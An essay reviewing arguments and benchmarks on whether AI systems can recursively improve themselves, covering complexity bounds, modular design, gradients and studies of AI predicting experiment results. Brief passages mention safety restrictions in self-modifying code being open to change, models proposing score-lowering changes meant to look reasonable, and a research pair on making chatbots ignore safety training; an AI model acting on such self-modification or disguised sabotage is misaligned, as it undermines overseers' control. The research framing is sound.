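The few bits that a closed system gains may be worthless. McCabe (2008), in *Re*, a message to the mailing list SL4, quotes an example from Peter de Blanc. A machine builds copies of itself and adds one to the model number on each copy. Only finitely many machines have a description as short as the first machine's, so this endless series must eventually include a more complex one. This refutes the claim that a machine can never output a more complex machine, but only the model number changes.

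A system can also become far more capable while its Kolmogorov complexity barely increases. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero began with little more than the rules of chess and a learning procedure, and became stronger than the best existing chess program by playing against itself. Its trained network had millions of parameters, but in principle anyone with the original code, the random seed and enough computing power could regenerate them, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity was hardly higher than the starting program's.

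Yudkowsky's extreme example is a program of a few hundred bits that simulates a universe. The simulation could contain civilizations of any size and skill, but all of them together would have no more Kolmogorov complexity than the program. He adds that random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity of all, so gaining bits doesn't make a system better at mathematics. McCabe notes that describing a billion PCs takes hardly more information than describing one, although a billion can do much more.

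The bound doesn't account for computing time. A short program could generate a complete table of perfect moves for checkers, so the table has a short description, but players who have it avoid an enormous calculation. *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, a discussion on LessWrong, makes the same point about self-improvement. A machine may only be able to build machines that it could have simulated, but the machine it builds can run much faster than the simulation.

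In a short proof that self-improvement is impossible, Yampolskiy overlooks the difference between problems a program can never solve and problems it can solve only slowly. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem. If it could rewrite itself into a program that solves it, the rewriting would be part of a solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which is a contradiction. Yudkowsky compares this sort of argument to inferring from Einstein's ability that his mother must have been a great physicist. The contradiction follows only if "can't solve" means "can't solve in any amount of time and by any route". A program that would need a thousand years for a problem might spend one year writing a successor that solves it in a day, which would be a very large improvement.

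Mahoney also deliberately excluded outside data from the bound. In a message that Denis (2008) quotes in *Re*, another post to the same list, Mahoney explains that self-improvement in the intended sense uses no outside information that wasn't available at the start. Machine learning, human education and evolution therefore don't count as self-improvement. Mahoney concedes that, under the paper's definitions, a self-improving program is no different from an ordinary program whose output improves the longer it runs.

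Any real self-improver would use external information and would soon exceed the limit for a closed system. If it flipped a coin in each generation and stored the results, it would gain a thousand bits in a thousand generations, a hundred times the limit, without becoming any better. Storing the pass-or-fail results of a thousand well-chosen experiments would also add at most a thousand bits, but might make it much better.

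So Mahoney's bound doesn't limit ability or the number of interlocking features in a design. It does help distinguish ignorance that only new data can fix from ignorance that an AI could in principle overcome without it. No amount of thinking can tell a closed system how a new chip behaves or what users will ask next year unless the answer follows from what it already knows. But the code and the data do determine whether a change to the training code will raise a model's score on a stored set of questions, so an AI that can't predict that result is short of computing time or understanding.

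### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues combine several of these results in a conjecture meant to explain why language models' current self-improvement loops tend to level off after a few rounds. By analogy with von Neumann's threshold, they propose that a system must be able to simulate its own operation, which they call introspection, before it can keep improving itself without help.

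The formal model is a program that uses Kleene's theorem to obtain its own code, simulates that code for at most T steps, scores the result, and writes a modified version as its successor. The limit T keeps the simulation from running forever, which also gets around Rice's theorem. But faithfully simulating T steps takes roughly as much work as running the program for T steps, or more, so this kind of introspection is closer to testing than to foresight.

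The paper states the conjecture in two ways that are not equivalent. In the careful version, a system in the formal model can sustain recursive self-modification only if its first self-improving program has this introspective design. The looser version makes introspection sufficient as well as necessary, because it adds that AI systems below a critical level of self-modeling stall or get worse, while those at or above it keep making real gains.

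Zhang and colleagues present one theorem as showing that an introspective program can turn into any other program through a finite series of self-modifications. In the proof, the program accepts every change and steps through all possible strings until it contains the target, and then a rule that already specifies the target installs it. For a target of only 1,000 bits, the search could take about 10³⁰¹ steps. The proof also depends on choosing a suitable modification rule. The paper states the theorem for every introspective program, but it fails for a program whose own rule is to leave its code alone, since that program will never become anything else. The argument does establish that the design puts no part of the code permanently beyond change. This matters for safety because a restriction written into the code can be changed too.

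Zhang and colleagues' theorem that introspection is necessary applies to systems that can compute and make any edit to any part of their own code without receiving that code from outside. Such a system can also make the empty edit, which writes out its entire code unchanged. Since it can't contain a literal copy of itself, it must hold a description of its code and a way to expand it, as a quine does. Most of this conclusion is already in the definition. An AI agent that opens the file containing its code falls outside the theorem, because Zhang and colleagues count the file as outside help. A system might also improve for a very long time without changing some parts of itself.

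The paper's remaining formal results are the application of Rice's theorem and a proof that its program is equivalent to a Gödel machine if the program finds changes by searching for proofs and scores them by checking proofs. In that form, the program has Schmidhuber's guarantee of optimality but also the Gödel machine's shortage of useful proofs.

The conjecture about AI extends these theorems by analogy, and the analogy has a weak point. Zhang and colleagues place blind mutation below the threshold, in the regime where von Neumann's machines degenerate. But in their own account of von Neumann, random changes to the tape produce more sophisticated machines once self-copying is possible. Evolution has also produced more capable organisms for billions of years without simulating them first. At most, introspection is necessary for improvement by design, and a defender of the conjecture would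 have to explain why designed improvement can't continue on partial self-knowledge backed by tests.

Zhang and colleagues claim that current language models fall short of the threshold, but they call this an architectural assessment that doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They base it partly on studies of how well models can report on and predict their own behavior, which give mixed results. They also point out that models trained repeatedly on their own output can deteriorate even with a perfect self-model, so introspection would not be enough.

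The theorems leave open whether the ability to self-improve would appear suddenly at some level of introspection or grow gradually. Foresight is a matter of degree, but a gradual change could still produce a threshold at the break-even rate. With the illustrative exponents used earlier and a tenfold rise in complexity per generation, a self-improver whose skill grows 3.9-fold loses about 1% of its directional accuracy each generation, while one whose skill grows 4.1-fold gains about 1.5%. The two would be hard to tell apart at first but very different after many generations. This threshold depends on how fast skill grows relative to complexity, and a system with a complete description of itself could be on either side of it.

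## How much of a design must be understood to improve it

No engineer understands every transistor in a modern processor or every parameter of a large language model, yet people keep improving both. So premise 1 of the original argument, that a designer's understanding has to keep up with the design, can't mean that the designer must understand all of the design. A designer can divide the work into modules, calculate which changes would improve the design without knowing why they work, edit the short instructions that produce the design instead of the design itself, or leave the details to software. Each method reduces how much the designer has to know, but only under certain conditions.

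### Modules

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of 1,000 parts and often stop to answer the phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten larger ones into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the subassembly he is working on.

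If the chance of an interruption is 1% per part, Tempus finishes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts, while Hora finishes nine subassemblies out of ten. Simon calculated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. J. H. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for an MIT course, explains that this is wrong, because Simon used the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per finished assembly. If p is the chance of an interruption at each part, the expected number of steps to join k parts is

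T(Tᵏ − 1)/(T − 1), where T = 1/(1 − p)

This gives 2,316,257 steps for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, a ratio of 1,973. For a watch of 10,000 parts, Hora would need ten times as many steps as before, but Tempus would need more than 10⁴⁵ steps.

The watchmakers already know how to build a watch, but a designer has to find out which changes help. Simon's example of a safe is closer to the designer's problem. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar needs only about 500. The clicks help so much because each dial gives its own signal and can be set without disturbing the others.

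Few real systems divide so cleanly. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if its modules interact weakly but not negligibly. In the short run, each module behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The temperature evens out within each room in hours and across the building in days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperature throughout the building.

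To improve one module of a modular system, a designer needs to know that module in detail and the rest only in summary. If modules stay the same size as the design grows, each change requires hardly any more knowledge, and *a*, the rate at which accuracy falls with complexity, stays near zero.

Weak interactions between modules can add up. Suppose a change typically has an effect of size 1 on its own module and a random side effect of size 0.01 on each of the others. If the designer ignores the side effects, the correlation between predicted and actual effects is 0.995 in a design with 100 modules, 0.71 with 10,000 and 0.1 with a million. If each module affects only a few neighbors, as the rooms in a building do, the correlation doesn't fall this way as the design grows. The warning sign of accumulated side effects is that every module passes its own tests but the assembled system performs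 worse than expected from those tests.

The designer may also have divided the system in the wrong places. Simon expected complex systems to be hierarchical mainly because hierarchical ones are the ones that have had time to evolve. Saltzer points out that a new system, such as the early World Wide Web, may come straight from its designers' heads with little or no hierarchy. Finding the right hierarchy can be very hard when thousands of wrong ones are equally plausible.

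### Whether modules remove the cost of complexity

In Fisher's model, every mutation shifts every trait. Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, modified the model in several ways that might reduce the slowdown in adaptation that Orr found, including modularity, where each mutation affects only some traits. They concluded that such changes can reduce the slowdown to a limited extent, but that Orr's finding is robust.

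Fisher's formula suggests why. With 400 traits, a random step one-fifth as long as the distance to the optimum helps 2.3% of the time. Suppose the traits are instead divided into four modules of 100, with the remaining distance spread evenly among them, and each mutation affects only one module. Affecting fewer traits makes a mutation more likely to help, but the distance within each module is only half the total, so the same step is two-fifths of that distance, which makes it less likely to help. The two effects cancel, and the chance is still 2.3%. If one module accounts for the whole distance, the chance is 16% for a mutation in that module and zero for the rest, or 4% on average. So modularity helps a little when some modules need more improvement than others.

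The burglar does so much better because each dial clicks when it is set correctly, whereas natural selection acts on the whole organism. An engineer who can score each of the four modules separately can change all four at once and keep only the changes that helped. Modularity is therefore much more useful to a designer who has separate feedback on each module, or some foresight about it, than to evolution, which has neither.

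### Gradients

Training a neural network gets a signal from all of its parameters at once. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by w₁ and then by w₂, with an error equal to the squared difference between its output and a target. If the input is 2, w₁ is 3, w₂ is 1 and the target is 5, the output is 6 and the error is 1.

Back-propagation, the standard method for training neural networks, starts from the error and works backward:

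1. A slight rise in the output raises the error twice as fast.
2. The output rises by 6 per unit of w₂, so the error rises by 12 per unit of w₂.
3. The output rises by 2 per unit of w₁, so the error rises by 4 per unit of w₁.

So training should reduce both parameters, and w₂ three times as much as w₁. Steps 2 and 3 both reuse the result of step 1. In a deep network, the calculation for each layer is reused for all the layers before it, so finding the slope for every parameter takes about as much work as two extra runs of the network. Together, these slopes make up the gradient. Measuring the slopes by changing one parameter at a time would take 7 billion extra runs in a model with 7 billion parameters. Random perturbations need more trials as the number of directions that matter grows.

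A gradient is a form of foresight, since it predicts the effect of every small change before anyone makes it. Nobody has to know what any parameter does. But it points in the direction in which the error falls fastest, which may not be the direction of the optimum. In a long, narrow valley, for example, the steepest way down leads mostly toward the valley floor rather than along it. For a bowl-shaped problem, the directional accuracy of the gradient is at least

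2√κ/(κ + 1)

where κ is the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest. The minimum is 0.2 for κ = 100 and 0.02 for κ = 10,000, and it doesn't depend on the number of parameters. So adding parameters reduces this guarantee only if it makes the valley narrower. Engineers have methods, such as carrying momentum over from earlier steps, that make progress along narrow valleys much faster.

Gradients work when the score changes smoothly and measures what the designer wants. If the step is too long, the error jumps instead of falling, which is easy to notice. If the score measures the wrong thing, the error keeps falling but the model doesn't become more useful. *Lossy self-improvement* (Nathan Lambert, 2026), a language model researcher's essay, describes a long-standing gap between models that are more accurate on paper and models that users find more productive.

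A gradient also tunes only the architecture it is given. The number of layers is a whole number, so the loss has no slope with respect to it, and a mechanism that nobody has invented has no parameters to adjust. Researchers can put several candidate mechanisms into one network and use training to select among them, but somebody has to propose them first. Lambert says AutoML, which tried to automate the search for architectures and settings, was hyped between 2017 and 2022 but never changed the job of an AI researcher.

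In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Lambert finds it reasonable to predict that AI will take over research on architecture and data selection for the current class of models within two to three years. AI agents would choose what to try and gradients would train each candidate, so the research would still depend on the agents' foresight or on many trials.

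### Short recipes

Ray Kurzweil replied to Allen and Greaves in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). They had written that evolution refined each of the brain's circuits individually. In a passage quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Kurzweil calls this impossible, because a design with that many unique circuits would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to specify. He estimates that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of information about the brain's design. He says this is enough for a brain with about 100 trillion connections because the design is redundant. The cortex, for instance, has around a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms that repeat much the same design.

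Estimates of how much information the genome contains depend on how far it can be compressed. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes Kurzweil's figure of about 50 million bytes, down from 800 million before compression. *One Half an Argument*, an essay on the website Edge, puts it at 23 million bytes and estimates that the brain's connections contain a million times as much information. Either figure is far too small for the genome to list the connections individually. According to the essay, the genome instead specifies processes that begin with randomness and then organize themselves.

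Kurzweil's argument refutes the claim that evolution specified every circuit separately. It doesn't limit how much information the brain acquires afterward, and Kurzweil concedes that experience and learning add a great deal, as they do in AI systems. Some brain regions may also be more redundant than others. Kurzweil mentions the billions of repeated patterns in the cerebellum, and the blogger who quotes his reply warns against confusing the cerebellum's complexity with the cerebrum's.

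The argument also doesn't show that anyone understands the recipe. Kurzweil and the biologist P. Z. Myers disagreed about how much the genome reveals about the brain's complexity, but according to Skepticblog, both accepted that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain by reading the genome. People would have to examine the brain itself. A single-letter change in the genome causes sickle-cell disease, which can damage the spleen, kidneys and bones. Doctors learned about this damage by studying patients.

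The code used to train a language model can be much smaller than the resulting network. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, can train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters, with about 600 lines of code, excluding software libraries. Most of what the network learns comes from gigabytes of text, so the code alone doesn't determine the network, but a designer can change one line and retrain it without working out how each parameter should change.

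Testing changes in small-scale runs works as long as those runs predict the results of full-size ones. If they don't, the designer may not find out until after an expensive full-size run. A short recipe makes it easier to write down possible changes, but not necessarily to predict their effects.

Lincoln Cannon's *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) replies to Allen differently, arguing that nobody needs to understand the brain if scanners become good enough to copy it. Kurzweil rejected simulating a whole brain without understanding how it processes information. His position is more useful for a self-improver. A perfect scan might produce a working mind, but like any complete copy, it wouldn't show engineers which connections to change.

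### Design software

Chip designers use a specialized programming language to describe what a circuit should do. Software turns the description into logic gates, places the gates and draws the wires between them. Other software checks the result. The designers can work on chips with billions of transistors because they rely on each gate to behave as its specification says.

In the late 1990s, the semiconductor industry's technology roadmap reported that the number of logic transistors on a chip was rising by 58% a year, while the number that one engineer could design in a month was rising by only 21%. If both trends had continued for ten years, designing a chip from scratch would have taken about 14 times as many engineers.

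The industry coped by using larger teams, better software and blocks of circuitry reused from earlier designs, and by filling much of each chip with memory, which repeats the same few cells. Progress continued even though design skill, measured as output per engineer, grew more slowly than the number of parts. This is weaker evidence about foresight, because the roadmap's figures measure how much work engineers get through rather than how well they predict the effect of a change, and because a transistor count overstates the number of features that must fit together.

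The method fails when something that the software leaves out starts to matter. Early design programs chose the logic gates before anyone knew how long the wires between them would be, so they used rough estimates of the delay in each wire. This hardly mattered while the gates caused most of the delay. But as transistors shrank, they became faster while the wires didn't, and the estimates became a serious source of error. Chips that met their speed targets according to the estimates missed them after layout, and fixing one slow path could create another. Engineers had to keep going back and forth between choosing gates and laying out the chip until software companies combined the two steps. A self-improver that relies on tools written for simpler systems could likewise find that each tool works as its makers intended but the finished design keeps missing its predicted performance.

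A designer doesn't have to understand the knowledge built into a tool, but somebody or something must have worked it out. An AI could write better tools for its successors, most easily where the results are simple to measure. Lambert expects that within a few years AI agents will optimize the software that trains and runs models from end to end, because measures such as training speed per processor are easy to check.

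### The good regulator theorem

These methods seem to conflict with a well-known theorem. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) set out to prove that anything that controls a system well must model it. One of its examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, whose aim has to vary with the bird's flight. If the theorem applied to designers in general, partial understanding of a design might not be enough to improve it.

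The proof makes these assumptions:

- Events in the system, S, occur with fixed probabilities.
- The regulator responds to each event with an action, R, which may be partly random.
- The event and the action together determine an outcome, Z, by a given rule.
- A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, meaning that the outcomes vary as little as possible.
- If several regulators are optimal, the theorem concerns only the simplest.

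All the actions an optimal regulator uses for a given event must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting probability toward the more common outcome would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator would not be optimal. The regulator can therefore drop all but one action for each event without changing the outcomes, which leaves a fixed rule that assigns one action to each event. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system.

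This is a very weak kind of model. If doing nothing leads to the same outcome whatever happens, the simplest optimal regulator always does nothing, and it still counts as a model under the theorem. Any constant outcome also gets the best entropy score, even a bad one, so an air traffic controller would count as optimal if every plane crashed. Conant and Ashby also say that some optimal regulators may not be models, although these are more complicated than necessary.

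Later work is also skeptical that the theorem applies widely. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls its premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life research has produced many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model. They prove a broader theorem about deterministic systems. If an agent can keep itself and its environment within some set of acceptable states, as a thermostat keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C, an observer can always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as information comes in. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the agent.

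*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) measures a regulator's success by how much it shortens the shortest possible description of the system's output. The more it shortens that description, the more the result favors regulator-system pairs that share a lot of information. This supports the idea that better control usually requires a better model, but it doesn't imply that the model must be complete.

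Conant and Ashby's theorem suggests that a designer's model only has to separate situations that call for different actions. If there are three possible changes to a design, the designer only needs to know which is best, although working that out might still take a lot of knowledge. But the theorem assumes the rule connecting actions to outcomes is known, and a designer's main difficulty is that nobody knows this rule for a successor that doesn't exist yet.

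### Making many changes work together

Lambert argues, from experience building language models, that the complexity brake still holds. Lambert expects AI to do a growing share of the work but doubts that each generation will bring bigger gains than the last without the process losing efficiency. Lambert therefore predicts "lossy self-improvement", in which progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

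This argument is most relevant to foresight where it discusses combining changes. AI agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the challenge in post-training, the tuning that follows initial training on text, lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other tasks.

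Interference between changes can limit progress even when every change works on its own. Suppose each change raises a score by 1 point, but each pair of changes interferes and lowers it by 0.1 points. Ten changes contain 45 pairs, so the total gain is 10 − 4.5, or 5.5 points. Twenty changes contain 190 pairs, and the total gain falls to 1 point. The second ten changes make the system worse, although each passed its own test. Measuring the effects of 20 changes and all their pairs takes at least 211 runs, and for 100 changes it takes at least 5,051. A designer with enough foresight to guess which pairs will interfere could skip most of those runs.

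Lambert gives two further reasons. The first is that many agents built on similar models propose similar solutions, and somebody has to direct them. Few people could think of 300 to 400 useful tasks for agents every day, and Lambert expects AI models to hit the same problem soon. Lambert also cites Amdahl's law, a rule about parallel computing. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of agents can make the whole more than ten times as fast. The second reason, which has little to do with understanding, is that companies have limited computing power and argue about how to use it.

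Lambert's description of the work is credible, but it doesn't show that AI will stay bad at combining changes. Managing interactions between changes is a skill, and AI has acquired other skills that researchers thought depended on human intuition. The essay's historical evidence is weaker. It includes a claim that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900, but patent counts depend on law and business habits as well as how hard discoveries are.

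By September 2026, in *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert expected AI to make the cycle of designing and testing experiments ten times faster in the near future, but did not expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses and building intuition. Lambert would expect a less predictable outcome if AI started to produce foundational breakthroughs that require imagination.

Other researchers disagree about how long this bottleneck will last. In a podcast that Lambert summarizes, Charlie O'Neill expects AI to take 5 to 10 years to make AI researchers ten times as productive, because the hard part is absorbing information and deciding which experiment to run next. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects this in about two years. Beren Millidge finds two years plausible if AI can run one experiment after another and learn from the results. O'Neill is describing a shortage of foresight, which AI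 could partly make up for with tests if it meets Millidge's condition.

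## Measuring how well AI predicts the results of AI experiments

O'Neill, Schulman and Millidge disagree about how soon AI will be good at deciding which experiment to run next. Several groups have measured part of that skill by asking AI models to predict the results of AI experiments, then comparing the predictions with the actual results.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built the first benchmark of this kind. Each question describes two research ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and asks which did better on a set of tests. The ideas and results come from conference papers. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea appeared after the training data cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main model.

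GPT-4.1, using a program that finds and summarizes relevant papers, chose correctly for about 52% of the pairs. Further training on 6,000 older pairs raised this to 77%. Wen and colleagues asked every question twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. They describe the 52% as no better than guessing, but tossing a coin each time would score 25%. A model whose two answers differed on a fifth of the pairs would have to be right on 65% of the rest to score 52%.

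The trained system also did better than people on 45 difficult pairs about language processing, scoring 64% against 49% for the majority vote of five experts. The gap is only seven pairs, and it shrinks to two if the vote is replaced by the answers of whichever expert turned out to be best on each topic. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that experts are bad at this task than that AI is better.

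Published papers leave out most of the ideas that failed. To get around this, Wen and colleagues tested the system on 33 pairs of ideas from an unpublished project in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours trying out each new idea. The system got 21 right, or 64%. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

The system may also have learned to recognize winners by surface features. Wen and colleagues checked 289 possible shortcuts, such as favoring the more mathematical idea. Accuracy averaged 81% when the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% when it pointed to the wrong one, so the system uses such features somewhat but doesn't depend on them.

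Small models can learn the task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 pairs from public leaderboards. Its accuracy rose from 20% to 77% under the same strict scoring. GPT-5, without this training, scored 61%.

But the test ideas came from the same years and leaderboards as the training ideas, so knowing what kinds of method tended to win at the time would help a model score well. When Mule and colleagues tested the trained model on more recent results from other fields, such as speech synthesis, it scored 46%, the same as GPT-5. That is well above 25%, but training no longer gave it an advantage. A self-improver would be in a similar position, because its successor is always newer than the examples it learned from.

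### Predicting the size of an effect

Knowing which of two ideas is better doesn't tell a designer whether either is worth trying. Bansal and colleagues therefore asked for numerical predictions of how 288 changes would affect scores in eight small machine-learning contests. Three AI models had proposed the changes, half of them meant to raise the score and half to lower it while still looking reasonable. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted best, with an R² of 0.49.

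The figure given earlier, that Claude Opus 5.5's first choice captures about 70% of the best idea's gain, assumes that predictions and real effects both follow normal curves. Their correlation is 0.7, the square root of 0.49. For a list of 100 ideas:

1. The highest prediction is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean prediction.
2. With a correlation of 0.7, the real effect of that idea is on average 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75, standard deviations above the mean effect.
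3. The idea that is really the best is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean effect.
4. So the designer's choice delivers 1.75/2.5, or 70%, of the best idea's advantage over an average one.

The 2.5 cancels out, so the answer doesn't depend on the list's length. The normal curve is only an approximation, since most of the 288 changes had small effects and a few had very large ones.

The 0.49 also pools eight contests, while a designer usually chooses among ideas for one system. Within single contests, Claude Opus 5.5's R² ranged from 0.94 for detecting toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. In the dog-breed contest, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change that it expected to do harm, a tenfold increase in a penalty that keeps parameters small. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would drop by 1.3 standard deviations, but it rose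 by 1.0.

The experiments included changes that were meant to fail, which widened the range of effects and made good and bad ideas easier to tell apart. The correlation would probably be lower for a self-improver choosing among ideas it already rated as promising. However, Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so some of what the models failed to predict was random variation in training, which lowered the measured correlation.

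All five models appeared to underestimate large effects, as any sensible forecaster would, because the largest effects are partly unpredictable. When a change raised the score by 2 standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a rise of about 1.2 on average, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, predicted about 0.5.

A designer needs to know the reverse relationship, or how large the real effect is, on average, when the model predicts a given size. The slopes of the two relationships multiply to R², so dividing R² by the reported slope gives the other one. For Claude Opus 5.5, 0.49 divided by 0.61 is about 0.8, which means that when it predicts a gain of 1 standard deviation, the real gain averages about 0.8 standard deviations. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for Kimi K3. A designer who took these predictions at face value would therefore slightly overestimate the real gains.

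Another measure of foresight is how often a model's proposed improvements raise the score. Claude Fable 5.1's did so 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 62% and Kimi K3's 52%.

### Experience and reasoning

In those tests, the models had to judge each change without any record of similar experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* measures how much such records help. It draws on 2,653 experiments in nine settings, from pretraining small language models to making a finished model run faster, which took 171,862 hours on H100 chips. Across five settings, giving Claude Opus 5 the results of earlier experiments in the same setting raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.51 to 0.77. (A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering.)

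Records improved predictions more than a better model or longer reasoning did. In one setting, the correlations of 13 models ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. Without records, raising Claude Opus 5 from its lowest reasoning effort to its highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89.

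The studies of paired ideas also found that training on past results helps more than reasoning. GPT-4.1 reached 77% accuracy when Wen and colleagues trained it only on which idea had won, but 48% when they trained it on its own explanations to reason before choosing. Mule and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. It raised accuracy to about 71% for models meant to reason first, but one version stopped writing out its reasoning during training. Another often wrote that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

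More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5.5, whose R² in the contests rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.49 at the highest. But the largest improvements come from having seen how similar changes turned out. A simple statistical method can also use past results, by finding the most similar experiments and predicting their median result. With records from the same setting, this method's correlation averaged 0.56 over the five settings, slightly better than Claude Opus 5 without records.

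The simple method predicts poorly when its records come from other settings. In a second test, on five pretraining settings, it predicted results in one setting from records of the other four, and its correlation averaged only 0.36. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.63 without any records and 0.73 with the same records.

An experiment with a variant of Muon, a method for updating a network's parameters during training, shows why. Similar changes had mostly helped in the other settings, so the simple method predicted a gain of 0.018. But this setting already used Muon, and the change made the model worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without any records, predicted it would be worse by 0.035.

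Records from the same setting raised Claude Opus 5's correlation by 0.27, while records from other settings raised it by 0.10. This suggests that records are most useful when the next system closely resembles the last one, and that understanding matters more as they diverge. Every experiment in a setting started from the same system, but a self-improver changes its starting point whenever it accepts an improvement, so its records gradually go out of date.

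New records also take more compute to produce as systems grow. An experiment on the 100-million-parameter model took about 18 H100-hours, while one on reinforcement learning for a 7-billion-parameter model took about 407. Claude Opus 5 had only 34 records in the second case, compared with 320 in the first, and it reached 0.62 rather than 0.90. The tasks also differed, so the shortage of records may not fully explain the gap.

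Better predictions led to better choices. When Claude Opus 5 picked three of 16 changes to try, giving it records from the same setting reduced its average shortfall from the best available change by 58%. Making the 16 predictions cost about $6, or 5% of the cost of a typical experiment. But over eight rounds and 24 experiments, starting with records raised the best gain by only 16%. The model that started without records was shown the results of each round, so it soon had some results to work from.

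### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets an easier task. The forecaster is given the first 20% of a training run, along with its settings, description and code, and predicts the rest of the curve. A designer must still run a fifth of the experiment, but a good forecast could let them skip the rest. The benchmark contains 682 real runs. A forecaster that just repeats the last observed value has a skill of 0, and a perfect one has a skill of 1.

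| Type of run | Best AI model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curves in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Mostly reward curves in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs that members of the public posted online | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The AI models' high skill on loss curves is weak evidence of foresight, because the curves are smooth and extending them without any information about the experiment works almost as well. The models have a larger advantage on the noisy reward curves, where the description of the experiment helps.

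Failures are the hardest to forecast. When shown one run that was about to fail and one healthy run, the best AI models picked out the failing one 73% of the time. When allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, AI models reading the curves and descriptions caught fewer than half the failures. A self-improving AI that relied on such warnings would run many of its failing experiments to the end.

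Experience helped here too. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs cut its error in predicting loss curves by 39%. Letting the models open files, run code and search the literature changed their skill by at most 0.11.

The best evidence of foresight comes from forecasts made before a change has taken effect. Zhao and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model many times. In some runs, they froze partway through training the parameters that represent words, which made the final result worse. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read descriptions of the runs and correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs. But a forecaster who assumed that every change does harm would have done equally well.

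So the researchers ran a second experiment that also included a helpful change, unfreezing parameters that had been frozen from early on. GPT-5.6 Sol again ordered all 36 pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 5 got 35 right. Without the descriptions, both models were close to chance. The models showed foresight, but about a single mechanism with large effects. Zhao and colleagues note that they did not test small or unfamiliar changes.

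### Research taste

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to pick good problems, design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the last two. The AI under test describes each experiment in words, and the same coding agent carries out everyone's experiments, so differences in programming ability don't affect the comparison. The eight unpublished tasks cover topics such as choosing training data, and each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task serves as the baseline.

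The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and an AI reaches it in 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, has 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since then (range 1.7 to 5.0 months).

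Final scores show no such acceleration. Measured against the best expert's score, they have doubled about every 15 months over the whole period, and Claude Opus 5.5 finishes only 14% ahead. The two trends are compatible because extra computing brings diminishing returns. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose from 0.84 to 2.30, while the final score rose from 1.01 to 1.14 times the expert's. That is about one and a half doublings of the multiplier, each of which corresponded to a gain of about 0.09 in the final score. The faster trend helps a lab reach known results sooner, but building a successor better than anything the lab could otherwise build depends more on final scores.

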